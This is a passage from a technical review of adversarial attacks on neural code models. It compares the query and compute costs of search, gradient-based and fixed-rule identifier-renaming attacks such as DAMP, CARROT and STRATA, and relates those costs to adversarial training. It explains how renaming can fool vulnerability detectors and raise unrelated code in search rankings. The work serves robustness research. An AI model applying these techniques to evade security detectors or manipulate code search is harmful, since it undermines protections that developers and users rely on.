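| ALERT | −42.9% | −21.5% | −0.70 points |
| WIR-Random | −35.0% | −20.8% | −0.67 points |
| RNNS | −38.9% | −21.1% | −0.62 points |

The largest loss in any single combination was 2.72 percentage points, and in some cases the success rate rose slightly.

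Running time falls less than the number of queries because the discarded candidates still take computation. With 30 candidates, ADVSEL runs 15 through the whole model and 15 through half of it:

$$15 \times 1 + 15 \times 0.5 = 22.5 \text{ forward equivalents}$$

ADVSEL cuts the number of queries by 50% but model computation by only 25%, because each query it avoids saves half a forward pass. A 42.9% reduction in queries should therefore save about 21.5% of computation, which matches the time saving measured for ALERT. The match is partly luck, since individual time savings ranged from 2% to 61%. Savings above 25% must have another cause as well, which Sun and colleagues don't identify.

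Even the 25% saving depends on storing each candidate's halfway state. Otherwise, the 15 selected candidates have to start again from the first layer, and the total returns to 30 forward equivalents. Sun and colleagues tested this on vulnerability detection. Without stored states, the attack took 14% longer than the original on CodeBERT and 27% longer on GraphCodeBERT. With stored states, it took 50% less time than the original on CodeBERT and 13% less on GraphCodeBERT. On CodeT5, filtering saved time even without stored states.

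Dropping half the candidates at random is simpler and avoids the half passes. On CodeT5, it lowered ALERT's success rate by an average of 2.6 points across the four tasks, compared with 0.7 for ADVSEL. For WIR-Random, the drop was 6.7 points with random selection and almost zero with ADVSEL. The ranking therefore helps much more when the candidates are random names than when ALERT has already selected them.

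ADVSEL looks most useful when queries are strictly limited. With at most 300 queries per program, it raised average success rates by 4.71% to 55.09% in relative terms, depending on the attack. But this comparison favours ADVSEL if the limit counts only complete runs of the model, because ADVSEL could then use 300 uncounted half runs on top of its 300 complete ones. In adversarial training, the small classifier would probably also need retraining as the model's weights change.

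### Combining structural changes and renaming

Two attacks from 2026 prioritize success rate over saving queries by searching for structural changes as well as names. Duan and colleagues' attack, STRIKE, uses a large language model to rewrite individual blocks of the program. It tries inserting code that has no effect, then replacing control structures, then reordering independent statements. If none of this works, it renames identifiers with the greedy search that takes up to 1,080 queries on the example function.

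STRIKE limits the number of queries used in failed attacks by stopping early. The renaming search ends after two rounds in a row without improvement, which could take 240 + 210 = 450 queries. With the published settings, each of the three structural searches ends after about 12 queries if it finds no improvement. An attack that makes no progress can therefore end after fewer than 500 queries, while ALERT may use about 2,830.

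On clone detection, STRIKE succeeded on an average of 35.50% of pairs, compared with 24.55% for CODA, but needed more queries than CODA. On vulnerability detection, STRIKE succeeded 98.54% of the time but used more queries than ALERT, which succeeded far less often. On summarisation, however, STRIKE succeeded on 73.51% of programs, compared with 48.44% for ALERT, and used the fewest queries of the three attacks tested.

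These query counts leave out the language model that writes the structural changes. Its output also needs more checking than a renaming does. Duan and colleagues used automatic checks on all three tasks but could run the altered programs only for part of the vulnerability-detection data. They don't claim that every rewrite preserves behaviour. In adversarial training, a rewrite that changes what the program does could make the example's label wrong.

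The other attack, HogVul (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), targets vulnerability detectors. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which changes many altered versions of a program step by step towards the best version found so far. When new names stop lowering the model's confidence, HogVul switches to structural changes, such as turning a "while" loop into a "for" loop, and later switches back to renaming. The paper reports an average improvement in success rate of 26.05% over earlier attacks.

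Swarm searches can take many queries. Zhang and colleagues tested a particle-swarm attack designed for English text, giving it the same names as RNNS. It needed 4.2 to 6.7 times as many queries as RNNS and succeeded less often. HogVul adapts that attack to code and switches between changing names and changing structure, which may shorten the search.

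## Gradient-based token replacement and what it costs

A search attack tests candidate names by running the model on each one. A gradient attack first uses one forward and one backward pass to estimate how much each name in the vocabulary would harm the model's prediction, then runs the model only on the names with the highest estimates. These estimates are often wrong, so the amount of computation a gradient attack needs depends mostly on how much checking and correcting it does.

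### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

The integers that represent names have no useful gradient, but the model looks up a vector for each integer, called an embedding, which can vary continuously. An attacker can therefore calculate how the loss would change if the embedding at some position moved slightly.

Suppose an attack replaces token $t$ with token $t'$ at every position in a set $P$. The change in the loss is approximately

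$$\Delta L \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top} \sum_{i \in P} g_i$$

where $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The formula is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line between the two embeddings. It is best known from HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017. *Vulnerable Code Search* applies the same formula to code, with a similarity score in place of the loss.

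The variable "buffer" in the C function buffer_empty appears twice. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the embedding of "buffer" were (1.0, 0.2), and the gradients at its two positions were (0.2, −0.4) and (0.3, −0.6), which add up to (0.5, −1.0). Three possible replacements would then score as follows:

| New name | Embedding | Difference from "buffer" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
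| queue | (0.4, −0.9) | (−0.6, −1.1) | +0.80 |
| buf | (0.9, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.5) | +0.45 |
| size | (1.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0 |

The attack would try "queue" first. It has not yet run the model on any of the three names.

One forward and one backward pass, which together take 3 forward equivalents of compute, produce the gradients at every position in the program. To score the vocabulary, the attacker multiplies the embedding table by the summed gradient of each identifier. For a transformer the size of CodeBERT, with 12 layers and embeddings of 768 numbers, scoring 15,000 names for each of the example function's eight identifiers takes about 0.18 billion operations. A forward pass over 250 tokens takes about 42 billion, so the scoring adds less than half a percent of a forward pass. A search attack would need 120,000 queries to test the same replacements, although it would measure their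 true effects.

### DAMP: a gradient step and a small search

Yefet and colleagues built their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), around this calculation. It renames one variable in five steps:

1. Represent the variable's name as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as a lookup, but the attacker can differentiate the multiplication.
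2. Run the model forwards and backwards, holding its weights constant.
3. Move the vector in the direction that raises the loss: $v' = v + \eta \nabla_v L$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Choose the name with the largest entry, an operation called argmax, because the vector no longer stands for a single name.
5. Rename the variable throughout the program and run the model to check whether its answer is now wrong.

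For a targeted attack, the third step moves in the opposite direction, towards a lower loss for the answer that the attacker wants.

The gradient's entry for a name $t'$ is $e_{t'}^{\top}\sum g_i$. This differs from the first-order estimate only by a term for the old name, which is the same for every candidate, so both methods rank the names identically. But after a very small step, the old name would still have the largest entry, because its entry starts at 1. Yefet and colleagues avoid this in their overview of the method by taking the argmax of the gradient itself.

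If the best name fails, DAMP can try the next best, or compute a new gradient from the renamed program and continue from there. Two settings control this breadth-first search. The width $w$ is the number of names it tries from each gradient, and the depth $D$ is the number of successive renamings. A search that never succeeds takes

$$(3 + w)\,(1 + w + \dots + w^{D-1}) \text{ forward equivalents}$$

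since each gradient costs 3 and leads to $w$ checks. Yefet and colleagues used a width of 2 and a depth of 2 on code2vec. In the example function, this means one gradient and two checks in the first round, then two gradients and four checks in the second:

$$3 \times 3 + 6 \times 1 = 15 \text{ forward equivalents}$$

The total can fall slightly, to 13, because checking a renamed program already involves a forward pass. An attacker who keeps the intermediate results from that pass needs only the backward pass to continue from that program.

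For the same function, WIR-Random may need 248 queries and MHM 3,000, but both can rename all eight identifiers, while DAMP renames only one. Running DAMP on each identifier in turn would take at most 99 forward equivalents, because all eight searches can share the first gradient. A DAMP attack takes 4 forward equivalents if it succeeds on its first check and 15 if it fails, so its compute use rises much less than MHM's as a model becomes more resistant.

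Since the first-order estimate is a sum over positions, an attack can also replace every name after a single gradient computation. *Vulnerable Code Search* repeats this for five rounds and keeps the best program it finds. The five gradients and a final check take about 16 forward equivalents for the whole function. The attack assigns replacements with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, so that different variables get different names.

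DAMP's results vary widely between models. It changed code2vec's answer for 94% of the programs the model had classified correctly, using at most 15 forward equivalents. Random and statistical naming succeeded less often with the same number of trials. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks that fill a blank in a C# program by choosing from a handful of variables. The attack succeeded 42% of the time against GGNN with three gradient steps (12 forward equivalents), but only 16% of the time against GNN-FiLM with ten steps (40 forward equivalents). The researchers suggest several reasons why code2vec is easier to fool, including its shallower network and its about 200,000 possible answers.

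A wider and deeper search would find more adversarial examples, but the computation grows exponentially with depth if the width is more than 1. A search with a width of 2 and a depth of 5 takes 155 forward equivalents. Yefet and colleagues report that with their settings the whole search took a few seconds at most.

### Memory

One-hot vectors can take up a lot of memory. For a batch of 32 programs with 250 tokens each and a vocabulary of 15,000, storing one such vector per token at 4 bytes a value takes

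$$32 \times 250 \times 15{,}000 \times 4 = 480{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 480 MB, and the gradient takes another 480 MB. Newer models have larger vocabularies. With the 151,665 tokens of OASIS, a code-search model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors alone would take 4.9 GB.

An attacker can avoid storing the one-hot vectors. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector equals the embedding table multiplied by the gradient with respect to the embedding, which the backward pass computes anyway. The attacker can use ordinary lookups, keep the embedding gradients, and multiply them by the table only at the positions under attack to score replacement tokens. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the gradients for the whole batch take about 25 MB. The scores take 2 MB for one variable per program, or 15 MB for all eight variables.

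The result is the same apart from rounding, and the lookups also save computation. Multiplying all 8,000 one-hot vectors by the table takes about 184 billion operations, roughly 14% of the computation in a batch's forward pass on a model the size of CodeBERT.

After this change, the model accounts for nearly all the memory. The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* used 7 GB on CodeT5+, which has 110 million weights, and 26 GB on OASIS. The weights of OASIS would take about 6 GB at 4 bytes each. Most of the rest is probably intermediate results kept for the backward pass, which a search attack doesn't need.

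### Choosing where to edit

DAMP calculates which name to insert but not which variable is the best one to rename. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, use gradients for both decisions. They call each place that an attack may edit a site. A site can be an existing name or a point where the attack may insert a new statement, such as a print statement with an arbitrary string. They write the altered program as

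$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z \cdot u$$

where $P$ is the original sequence of tokens, $z$ contains a 1 for each token that the attack changes and a 0 for the others, and $u$ contains the replacements. The attack may edit at most $k$ sites.

A switch between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so Srikant and colleagues temporarily allow fractions. A site might be 70% selected, with a replacement that is 60% "queue" and 40% "limit". The attack repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, a method called projected gradient descent. At the end, it treats the fractions as probabilities and samples the actual edits from them.

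The joint version of the attack updates sites and replacements together and runs for 10 iterations. The alternating version updates the sites first, then the replacements, so each iteration needs two gradients, but 3 iterations are enough. Srikant and colleagues found that the loss changes abruptly between neighbouring points, so a single gradient is unreliable. They therefore use randomised smoothing, which adds small random changes to $u$ and combines the results of 10 samples.

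They tested these versions on a sequence-to-sequence model that names Python functions, using 2,800 functions whose names it had predicted perfectly. The success rate here is the share of correctly predicted output tokens that become wrong. The forward equivalents below follow from the number of iterations and leave out the final sampling:

| Attack | Forward equivalents | Success, 1 site | Success, 5 sites |
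|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, one gradient | 3 | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Joint | 30 | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating | 18 | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint, smoothed | 300 | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating, smoothed | 99–180 | 30.25% | 51.68% |

The top row is the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The range in the bottom row depends on whether the attack uses 10 samples for every update or only when it updates the replacements.

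Choosing the sites to edit, rather than using random ones, raises the attack's success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points but takes 6 to 10 times the computation. Smoothing the alternating attack adds another 7 or 8 points but multiplies the computation by another 5 to 10. Allowing more edits raises the success rate much more and needs no extra gradients. The simplest attack with five random sites succeeds more often than the most elaborate attack with one site, and it takes 3 forward equivalents of computation instead of 99 or more. A developer generating training examples usually has no reason to limit the number of edits.

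Srikant and colleagues report that choosing both sites and replacements at random never changed a correct output token, even with five sites. This result may be specific to their model and test programs, since random names often changed code2vec's prediction in Yefet and colleagues' tests.

### CARROT: using gradients to shortlist names

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced CARROT, which combines the gradient with a hill-climbing search. In each round, its renaming attack computes a gradient for one identifier and uses it to score the legal names in the vocabulary. It then runs the model on the best 40 and adopts the most harmful one if it lowers the probability of the correct answer. One round takes 43 forward equivalents, 3 for the gradient and 40 for the candidate names, so the published limit of 50 rounds allows 2,150, more than eight times WIR-Random's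 worst case.

CARROT's score differs from the first-order estimate in one respect:

$$S(t') = \frac{(e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top} g}{\lVert e_{t'} - e_t \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for the identifier. Dividing by the distance between the two embeddings favours names that lie in the right direction, even if they are close to the original. In the two-number example, "queue" scores 0.64 and "buf" scores 0.88, so CARROT would rank "buf" first, whereas DAMP would choose "queue". A straight-line estimate is generally more reliable over short distances, but a nearby name may also have less effect.

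The paper compares CARROT with MHM on three models (GRU, LSTM and ASTNN) and three tasks (classifying programs, detecting clones and predicting defects). On TITAN Xp GPUs, CARROT's renaming attack took an average of 2.6 seconds and 174 model runs to produce an adversarial example, while MHM took 5.8 seconds and 457 runs. Each round of CARROT takes about 40 runs, so it typically needed four or five rounds. Its backward passes therefore added as much computation as perhaps 10 more forward runs. Including these, CARROT used about 60% less model computation than MHM.

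The gradient thus saves a little over half the time, far less than the comparison between DAMP and MHM would suggest. More than 90% of CARROT's model computation still goes to testing candidates. CARROT was more effective than MHM on average, but MHM did much better when attacking two tree-based models, ASTNN and TBCNN, on clone detection. In the attack logs, CARROT often got stuck at a point where none of its candidates improved on the current program. MHM can escape from such points by accepting a worse name.

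### Where gradients don't help

Many program transformations, such as swapping two statements or replacing one operator with another, have no derivative because they can't be made in small steps, as Yefet and colleagues point out. CARROT therefore inserts and deletes statements by random search. The search took 2.1 seconds and 210 model runs per adversarial example. It was no slower than the renaming attack but was less effective on average.

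Attackers can partly get around this by choosing the structure first and using the gradient only to pick a name within it. DAMP can add an unused variable with a random name at the end of a function, then use the gradient to rename it. This changed code2vec's prediction for 78% of programs, compared with 94% when DAMP renamed an existing variable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the gradient in much the same way to complete program sketches, which are transformed programs with a name or string left open. In both cases, the gradient can't show whether a different structure would have worked better.

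Even for names, the estimate is approximate. The first omitted term grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings, and an attack can't take a smaller step because it has to land on a real name. *Vulnerable Code Search* shows the effect of these errors over several rounds. When its attack kept the latest round's output, the average result stopped improving after three rounds and then fluctuated. Keeping the best program from all rounds solved this, but doubling the computation from five rounds to ten still added less than 0.02 to the similarity score.

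Names that consist of several tokens are also harder to replace. Code2vec stores a whole variable name as one vocabulary entry, but most newer models split names into subword tokens, so "max_buffer_len" may become five tokens or more. The gradient scores each token separately and doesn't account for how the tokens interact. It also can't evaluate a replacement with more tokens than the original, because the input has no positions for the extra ones. The graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked split names into single characters, and DAMP produced names such as "scsqbhj".

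*Vulnerable Code Search* replaces each subword token with exactly one other token and leaves separators such as underscores in place. The OASIS tokenizer may attach a bracket to a name in one place and a space in another, so the same variable can correspond to two different tokens, and the attack then has to find a matching pair of replacements. These restrictions, and others that preserve naming style, left about 15,100 of CodeT5+'s 32,103 tokens and about 36,700 of OASIS's 151,665 as candidates. Scoring them still takes only one gradient, but the CPU also has to parse the code and check the names. Work outside the GPU took 12% to 15% of the total time.

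### Attacking a model without its weights

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target model can compute them on a surrogate, another model whose weights are available. The resulting adversarial examples may also fool the target. If no suitable surrogate exists, the attacker can train one to imitate the target's answers, but this requires querying the target many times in advance.

The strongest evidence that surrogates work for code comes from *Vulnerable Code Search*, in which the attacker renames identifiers in an unrelated program to make it more similar to a search query and so rank higher. The researchers used CodeT5+ as the surrogate and tested the altered programs on three other models that were larger or closed. On 10,000 pairs of queries and Python programs, the similarity score (100 means identical) rose by an average of 38.9 points on CodeT5+, 18.2 on OASIS, 27.1 on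 the closed model Voyage-code-3 and 39.3 on Nomic-embed-code, which has 7 billion weights. On each of the three other models, the score rose for about 99% of the pairs.

Transfer takes far fewer queries than search. CodeAttack, a search attack that the researchers adapted for comparison, made 10.8 million calls to Voyage-code-3 for 1,000 pairs and raised the score by 5.2 points. The transferred attack raised it by 28.0 points with 1,000 calls, one for each finished program.

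The saving over DAMP is much smaller. Running DAMP directly on OASIS took 81 minutes for 1,000 pairs and added 10.5 points, while the transferred attack took 47 minutes and added 18.7. Most of the time saved comes from attacking a smaller model, CodeT5+. When the researchers ran their own attack directly on OASIS, it took about 72 minutes per 1,000 pairs (12 hours for 10,000). CodeT5+ has a fourteenth as many weights as OASIS, but attacking it took two thirds as long, so running time depends on much more than model size.

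However, gradients explain only part of this success. The attack also favours tokens that resemble words in the query, and the researchers measured what happened when they removed either component:

| Version of the attack | Rise on CodeT5+ (surrogate) | Rise on Nomic-embed-code (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| Without the gradient | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| Without the preference for query words | 30.9 | 22.7 |

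Inserting words from the query and following the surrogate's gradient are equally valuable on the surrogate. On the target, inserting query words works much better, and adding the gradient raises the score by only 4 more points. A vulnerability detector or clone detector has no query to copy from, so an attack on one would lack the component that transfers best.

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that DAMP's adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same data, such as from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. But in *Vulnerable Code Search*, examples that DAMP generated on OASIS did transfer. They raised the similarity score by 10.8 points on CodeT5+ and 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code, at least about as much as on OASIS. The difference must therefore come largely from the models and the task. In code search, any rise in similarity counts as progress, whereas an attack on a classifier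 succeeds only if the prediction changes. The code-search models may also share training data, which the researchers mention as a possible cause but couldn't confirm.

A developer who has the target's weights might still use a surrogate to save computation, since a pass through CodeT5+ takes roughly a sixtieth as much as a pass through a model with 7 billion weights. But the surrogate's gradients would reflect its own weaknesses and wouldn't change as the target learned to resist the attack.

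## Attacks that choose names by a fixed rule

A fixed-rule attack picks names at random or from a table prepared in advance. This avoids running the model forwards and backwards on every program, which even the simplest gradient attack must do before it can choose a name.

### How STRATA chooses a name

STRATA, which Springer and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2021, attacks the method-naming model code2seq. This model splits names into tokens, so "maxBufferLen" becomes "max", "buffer" and "len". It represents each name as the sum of the embeddings of its first five tokens.

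Springer and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in the training data with the norm (length) of its embedding. Rare tokens had small norms, fairly common tokens had large ones, and the most common tokens had small ones. This pattern appeared in all four code2seq models they trained, three on Java and one on Python. Training changes an embedding only when its token appears, and about 90% of the embeddings hardly moved from their random starting values. The researchers suggest that the most common tokens occur in too many contexts to be informative.

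A token with a large norm contributes more to the name's embedding, so it should disturb the model more. The attack uses this in four steps:

1. Make a table of promising tokens, once for the whole attack. The white-box version takes the tokens with the largest norms, and the black-box version takes the most frequent tokens in the training data.
2. Choose one of the program's local variables at random.
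3. Draw a token from the table at random and write it five times in a row.
4. Rename the variable throughout the program.

A variable called "buffer" might become "missionMissionMissionMissionMission". The repetition makes the summed embedding as long as possible. For five tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_5$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert e_1 + \dots + e_5 \rVert \le \lVert e_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert e_5 \rVert$$

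and the two sides are equal only if all five vectors point in the same direction, as five copies of one token do. Five copies therefore have five times the norm of one. Five different tokens of equal norm, with embeddings at right angles to each other, would reach only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times. A sixth copy would add nothing, because code2seq ignores it.

For the model trained on the smallest Java dataset, the table held 1,000 of 71,766 tokens in the white-box version and 1,800 in the black-box version. Sorting the tokens took no queries, but finding the best table size did. Springer and colleagues tried a range of sizes and kept the one that lowered F1 the most on the test programs. Each size took about 40,000 forward passes, one for every Java test method with a local variable. An attacker can skip this search by using a table from another model. A norm table from the medium-sized Java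 dataset lowered the small model's F1 to 0.253, compared with 0.214 for the model's own table.

### Repetition matters as much as the choice of token

The same study separates the effect of the token from the effect of repeating it. On test methods with a local variable, the small Java model had an F1 of 0.369 before any attack and the following scores afterwards:

| New name | Any token | Large norm | High frequency |
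|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.372 |
| Five different tokens | 0.350 | 0.263 | 0.284 |
| One token, five times | 0.310 | 0.214 | 0.231 |

A single token had almost no effect, even if it had a large norm. Repeating an arbitrary token lowered F1 by 0.059, and repeating one with a large norm lowered it by 0.155. The frequency table worked nearly as well as the norm table, so the attacker gains little from having the weights.

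The model often copies the repeated token into its answer. When the token came from the norm table, it appeared in 37% to 59% of the predicted method names, depending on the Java model, compared with less than 4% for arbitrary tokens.

### The comparison with a gradient attack

Springer and colleagues conclude that STRATA beats comparable gradient attacks on code2seq. They compare their results with those that Ramakrishnan and colleagues published in 2020 for a gradient attack with a single step:

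| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, renaming a variable | 0.414 | 0.389 | 6.1% |
| Gradient, inserting a print statement | 0.414 | 0.312 | 24.7% |
| Gradient, worst of eight transformations | 0.414 | 0.246 | 40.6% |
| STRATA, by norm | 0.425 | 0.316 | 25.6% |
| STRATA, by frequency | 0.425 | 0.328 | 22.8% |

STRATA's scores are higher here than in the previous table because this test includes methods without local variables, which STRATA can't attack. It does much more damage than gradient-based renaming. The white-box version does barely more damage than the print statement, and the black-box version does slightly less.

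The comparison has two weaknesses. Springer and colleagues copied the gradient attack's figures from the earlier paper, so the two attacks were tested on different models. Both groups used the same Java dataset, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on a random sample of 150,000 methods, and their model had a different baseline F1.

The more serious problem is that the names differ in length. The gradient attack fills a single hole with one token, while STRATA inserts five. With one token, STRATA's norm table lowered F1 by only 0.007, compared with 0.025 for the gradient attack, even though the gradient test included methods that have no variable to rename. STRATA's advantage in renaming therefore seems to come from the longer name rather than from a better way of choosing tokens.

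A gradient attack could also use longer names without computing more gradients. Because code2seq adds up the token embeddings, all five positions in a name have the same gradient, so the same token has the best first-order estimate in each. The attack would therefore repeat one token, as STRATA does, but would choose it for the particular program. The estimate would be less reliable over such a large change, and neither group tested this version.

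An appendix to the STRATA paper does compare the two attacks on the same model. The gradient attack lowered F1 from 0.363 to 0.243, and STRATA lowered it to 0.212. This test is fairer, but the appendix doesn't specify which transformations the gradient attack used. The gradient attack's effect was far larger than the copied figure for renaming, so it may have used several transformations. Springer and colleagues also attacked a model trained to resist the gradient attack. Its F1 was 0.342 under that attack but only 0.240 under STRATA, so the training gave it little protection against long names of this kind.

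STRATA's speed advantage is much clearer, although the appendix gives only rough times. On the 24-core machine where the gradient attack took several hours, marking the local variables took less than five minutes, and generating 20,000 adversarial examples then took seconds. A GPU narrows the gap: at the speed Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported, the gradient attack would need about 12 minutes for 20,000 programs. STRATA is still many times faster once the variables are marked, which an attacker has to do only once.

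### Random and statistical names against DAMP

Yefet and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed rules in their tests on code2vec. They gave DAMP, their gradient-guided search, and two simpler methods the same number of trials per program. One method drew names at random from the vocabulary. The other used label statistics, scoring each variable name $v$ for a method name $y$ by

$$\text{score}(y, v) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } v \text{ in methods named } y}{\text{all occurrences of } v}$$

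and trying the names with the highest scores. A variable name that occurs almost only in methods called "sort", for example, should push the prediction towards "sort". The table shows the share of correct predictions that survived each untargeted attack:

| Change to the program | DAMP | Random names | Label statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 6.0% | 34.1% | 53.5% |
| Add an unused variable | 21.8% | 54.9% | 84.0% |

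Choosing names by label statistics did worse than choosing them at random. This may be because the highest-scoring names all point to the same label, so if one fails, the others probably will too. The rule is better suited to targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In those attacks, it beat DAMP at renaming for 4 of 10 labels, though usually by a small margin.

Equal trials do not mean equal computation. DAMP's six trials take up to 15 forward equivalents, which would pay for 15 random names. If all programs were equally easy to fool, the share of predictions that survived 15 random names would be

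$$0.341^{15/6} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8%, almost as low as DAMP's 6.0%. In practice, the programs that survive the first six names are likely to be harder to fool, so the true share would be higher. DAMP still comes out ahead, but perhaps by much less than the table suggests.

Random naming can also have little effect. On the two graph networks in the same study, randomly changing the characters in a name altered fewer than 5% of predictions, far fewer than DAMP did.

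Random names are more useful when the attack can also change the program's structure. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested eight transformations on code2seq, used random names wherever a transformation needed one, and kept the most harmful version of each program. F1 fell from 0.414 to 0.295, compared with 0.246 when they chose the names by gradient. Random names did about 70% as much damage as gradient-chosen names, with 8 forward equivalents per program instead of about 29. Randomly renaming a local variable had no effect on F1 by itself, so the damage came mostly from other changes, such as added statements.

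### Would the frequency rule work on Transformers?

Springer and colleagues expected the link between a token's frequency and the norm of its embedding to extend to other code models. STRATA would work on a Transformer such as CodeBERT only if frequent tokens had large embeddings and large embeddings harmed the model's predictions.

Evidence on the first condition is mixed and comes from models of ordinary language. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of the language model OLMo-1B early in training. In the version that used the same embedding table for reading and predicting tokens, norms followed STRATA's pattern, rising with token frequency and then falling for the most common tokens. In the version with separate tables, the norms in the input table were all similar. CodeBERT shares its table, which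 favours STRATA. However, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier research in which frequent tokens had much smaller norms than rare ones, the opposite of the pattern STRATA relies on.

The second condition looks doubtful. Springer and colleagues also tested a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the program in both directions. Its embeddings showed the same link between frequency and norm, but tokens from STRATA's table were no more harmful than random ones. They suspect that code2seq is vulnerable because it adds up the token vectors in a name. A Transformer, like the BiLSTM, keeps the tokens in separate positions, so five copies of a token don't form one very long vector. CodeBERT also rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer, which would remove most of the difference in norm.

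No published study appears to have tested STRATA on a Transformer code model. It isn't among the 12 attacks that Du and colleagues reviewed in 2023, or among those that Duan and colleagues compared in 2026, which all use searches.

MHM and WIR-Random both mislead Transformers with random names, but they query the model to find the names that work. A single random name chosen without querying the model would probably achieve little on classification tasks. Du and colleagues ran a version of WIR-Random that could rename only one identifier in CodeBERT's input, within one kind of statement. Even though it could test several random names and keep the best, it succeeded on at most 3.1% of programs in clone detection and 3.0% in vulnerability detection. On code summarisation, which is closer to code2seq's task, it succeeded on 46.8% when it renamed the function or a parameter.

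A fixed-rule attack could partly compensate by renaming every identifier at once, since renaming more identifiers takes no more queries. When WIR-Random was allowed to rename three identifiers in "for" statements instead of one, its success rate on clone detection rose from 3.1% to 14.3%, although it also had more names to test.

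## How attack cost limits adversarial training

STRATA and other fixed-rule attacks choose a name without running the model, while a search such as MHM may run it thousands of times. Even the slowest attack takes only minutes on a single program. Adversarial training multiplies that time by the number of training programs, and again by the number of times the developer regenerates the examples, so whether the training is feasible can depend on the choice of attack.

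### The total cost

The cost of adversarial training is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{train}} + N \times R \times C_{\text{attack}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training programs, $C_{\text{attack}}$ is the cost of attacking one of them, and $R$ is the number of refreshes, counting the first time the developer generates the examples. $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of learning from the programs once they exist. This is also higher than in ordinary training, because the model usually learns from both the original and the adversarial version of each program. Ordinary training takes 3 forward equivalents per program in each epoch (one pass through the training set), and training on both versions takes 6. Over $E$ epochs, the attacks therefore need less computation than the training only if

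$$R \times C_{\text{attack}} < 6E$$

If the adversarial examples are refreshed only once in ten epochs, an attack can use up to 60 forward equivalents per program before it takes more compute than the training itself. If they are refreshed every epoch, the limit for each refresh falls to 6, which is enough for one gradient and three checks but too little for a search.

The table shows how many epochs of ordinary training on the same model take as much computing as one refresh. The figures for the two searches are the average query counts Du and colleagues measured on CodeBERT for clone detection.

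| Attack | Forward equivalents per program | Equivalent epochs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, unchecked | 0 | 0 |
| One gradient, unchecked | 3 | 1 |
| Eight transformations, names chosen by gradient | 29 | 10 |
| Smoothed alternating attack, one iteration | 33–60 | 11–20 |
| WIR-Random | 248 | 83 |
| MHM | 1,884 | 628 |

Srikant and colleagues, who designed the smoothed alternating attack, recommend running it for only one to three iterations when generating training examples. Even one iteration per program takes at least as much computation as 11 epochs of ordinary training.

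### Four schedules

The most demanding schedule is to run attacks at every training step. The developer attacks each batch of programs using the model's current weights, then immediately trains on the results. Each program gets a new adversarial example in every epoch, so ten epochs require ten attacks per program.

A developer can instead pause training once per epoch and attack the whole training set. This takes as many attacks, but the weights stay the same while the attacks run, so many machines can share the work. To reduce the number of attacks, the developer has to regenerate the adversarial examples less often than once per epoch.

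*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of attacks by running them only in some epochs. It trains on the original programs in every epoch. In every $\tau$-th epoch, it also goes through the data a second time, attacking each batch and training on the results. With ten epochs and $\tau = 5$, each program is attacked twice instead of ten times. The adversarial examples are always new because the attack and the training still alternate batch by batch.

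In the third schedule, the developer trains a model normally, attacks every training program, and then trains a new model on the original and adversarial programs together. This takes only one attack per program, but the developer has to train two models.

Adversarial training takes the least computation when the developer runs the attack only for a final fine-tuning pass, which continues training the existing model instead of starting again. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses this approach for CodeGPTSensor+, a model that distinguishes human-written code from code written by a language model. To limit the computation, the researchers attacked a random 10% of the training set, then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial programs. If each adversarial example appears once, this mixture is a third the size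 of the original training set, so the fine-tuning also takes little computation.

### Why adversarial examples go stale

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model has when the attack runs. Suppose renaming "buffer" to "queue" makes a vulnerability detector miss a flaw. After training on the renamed function, the detector may recognise the flaw under either name, and the example is hardly more useful for further training than the original program. A different name, such as "limit", may still mislead the detector, but the developer would have to run another attack to find it.

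The old example's loss therefore cannot exceed the highest loss a new attack could find, and is usually lower. If examples are generated once per epoch for 150,000 programs, with batches of 32, the weights have been updated about 4,700 times by the time the model reaches the last examples. Examples generated once before retraining come from an entirely different set of weights.

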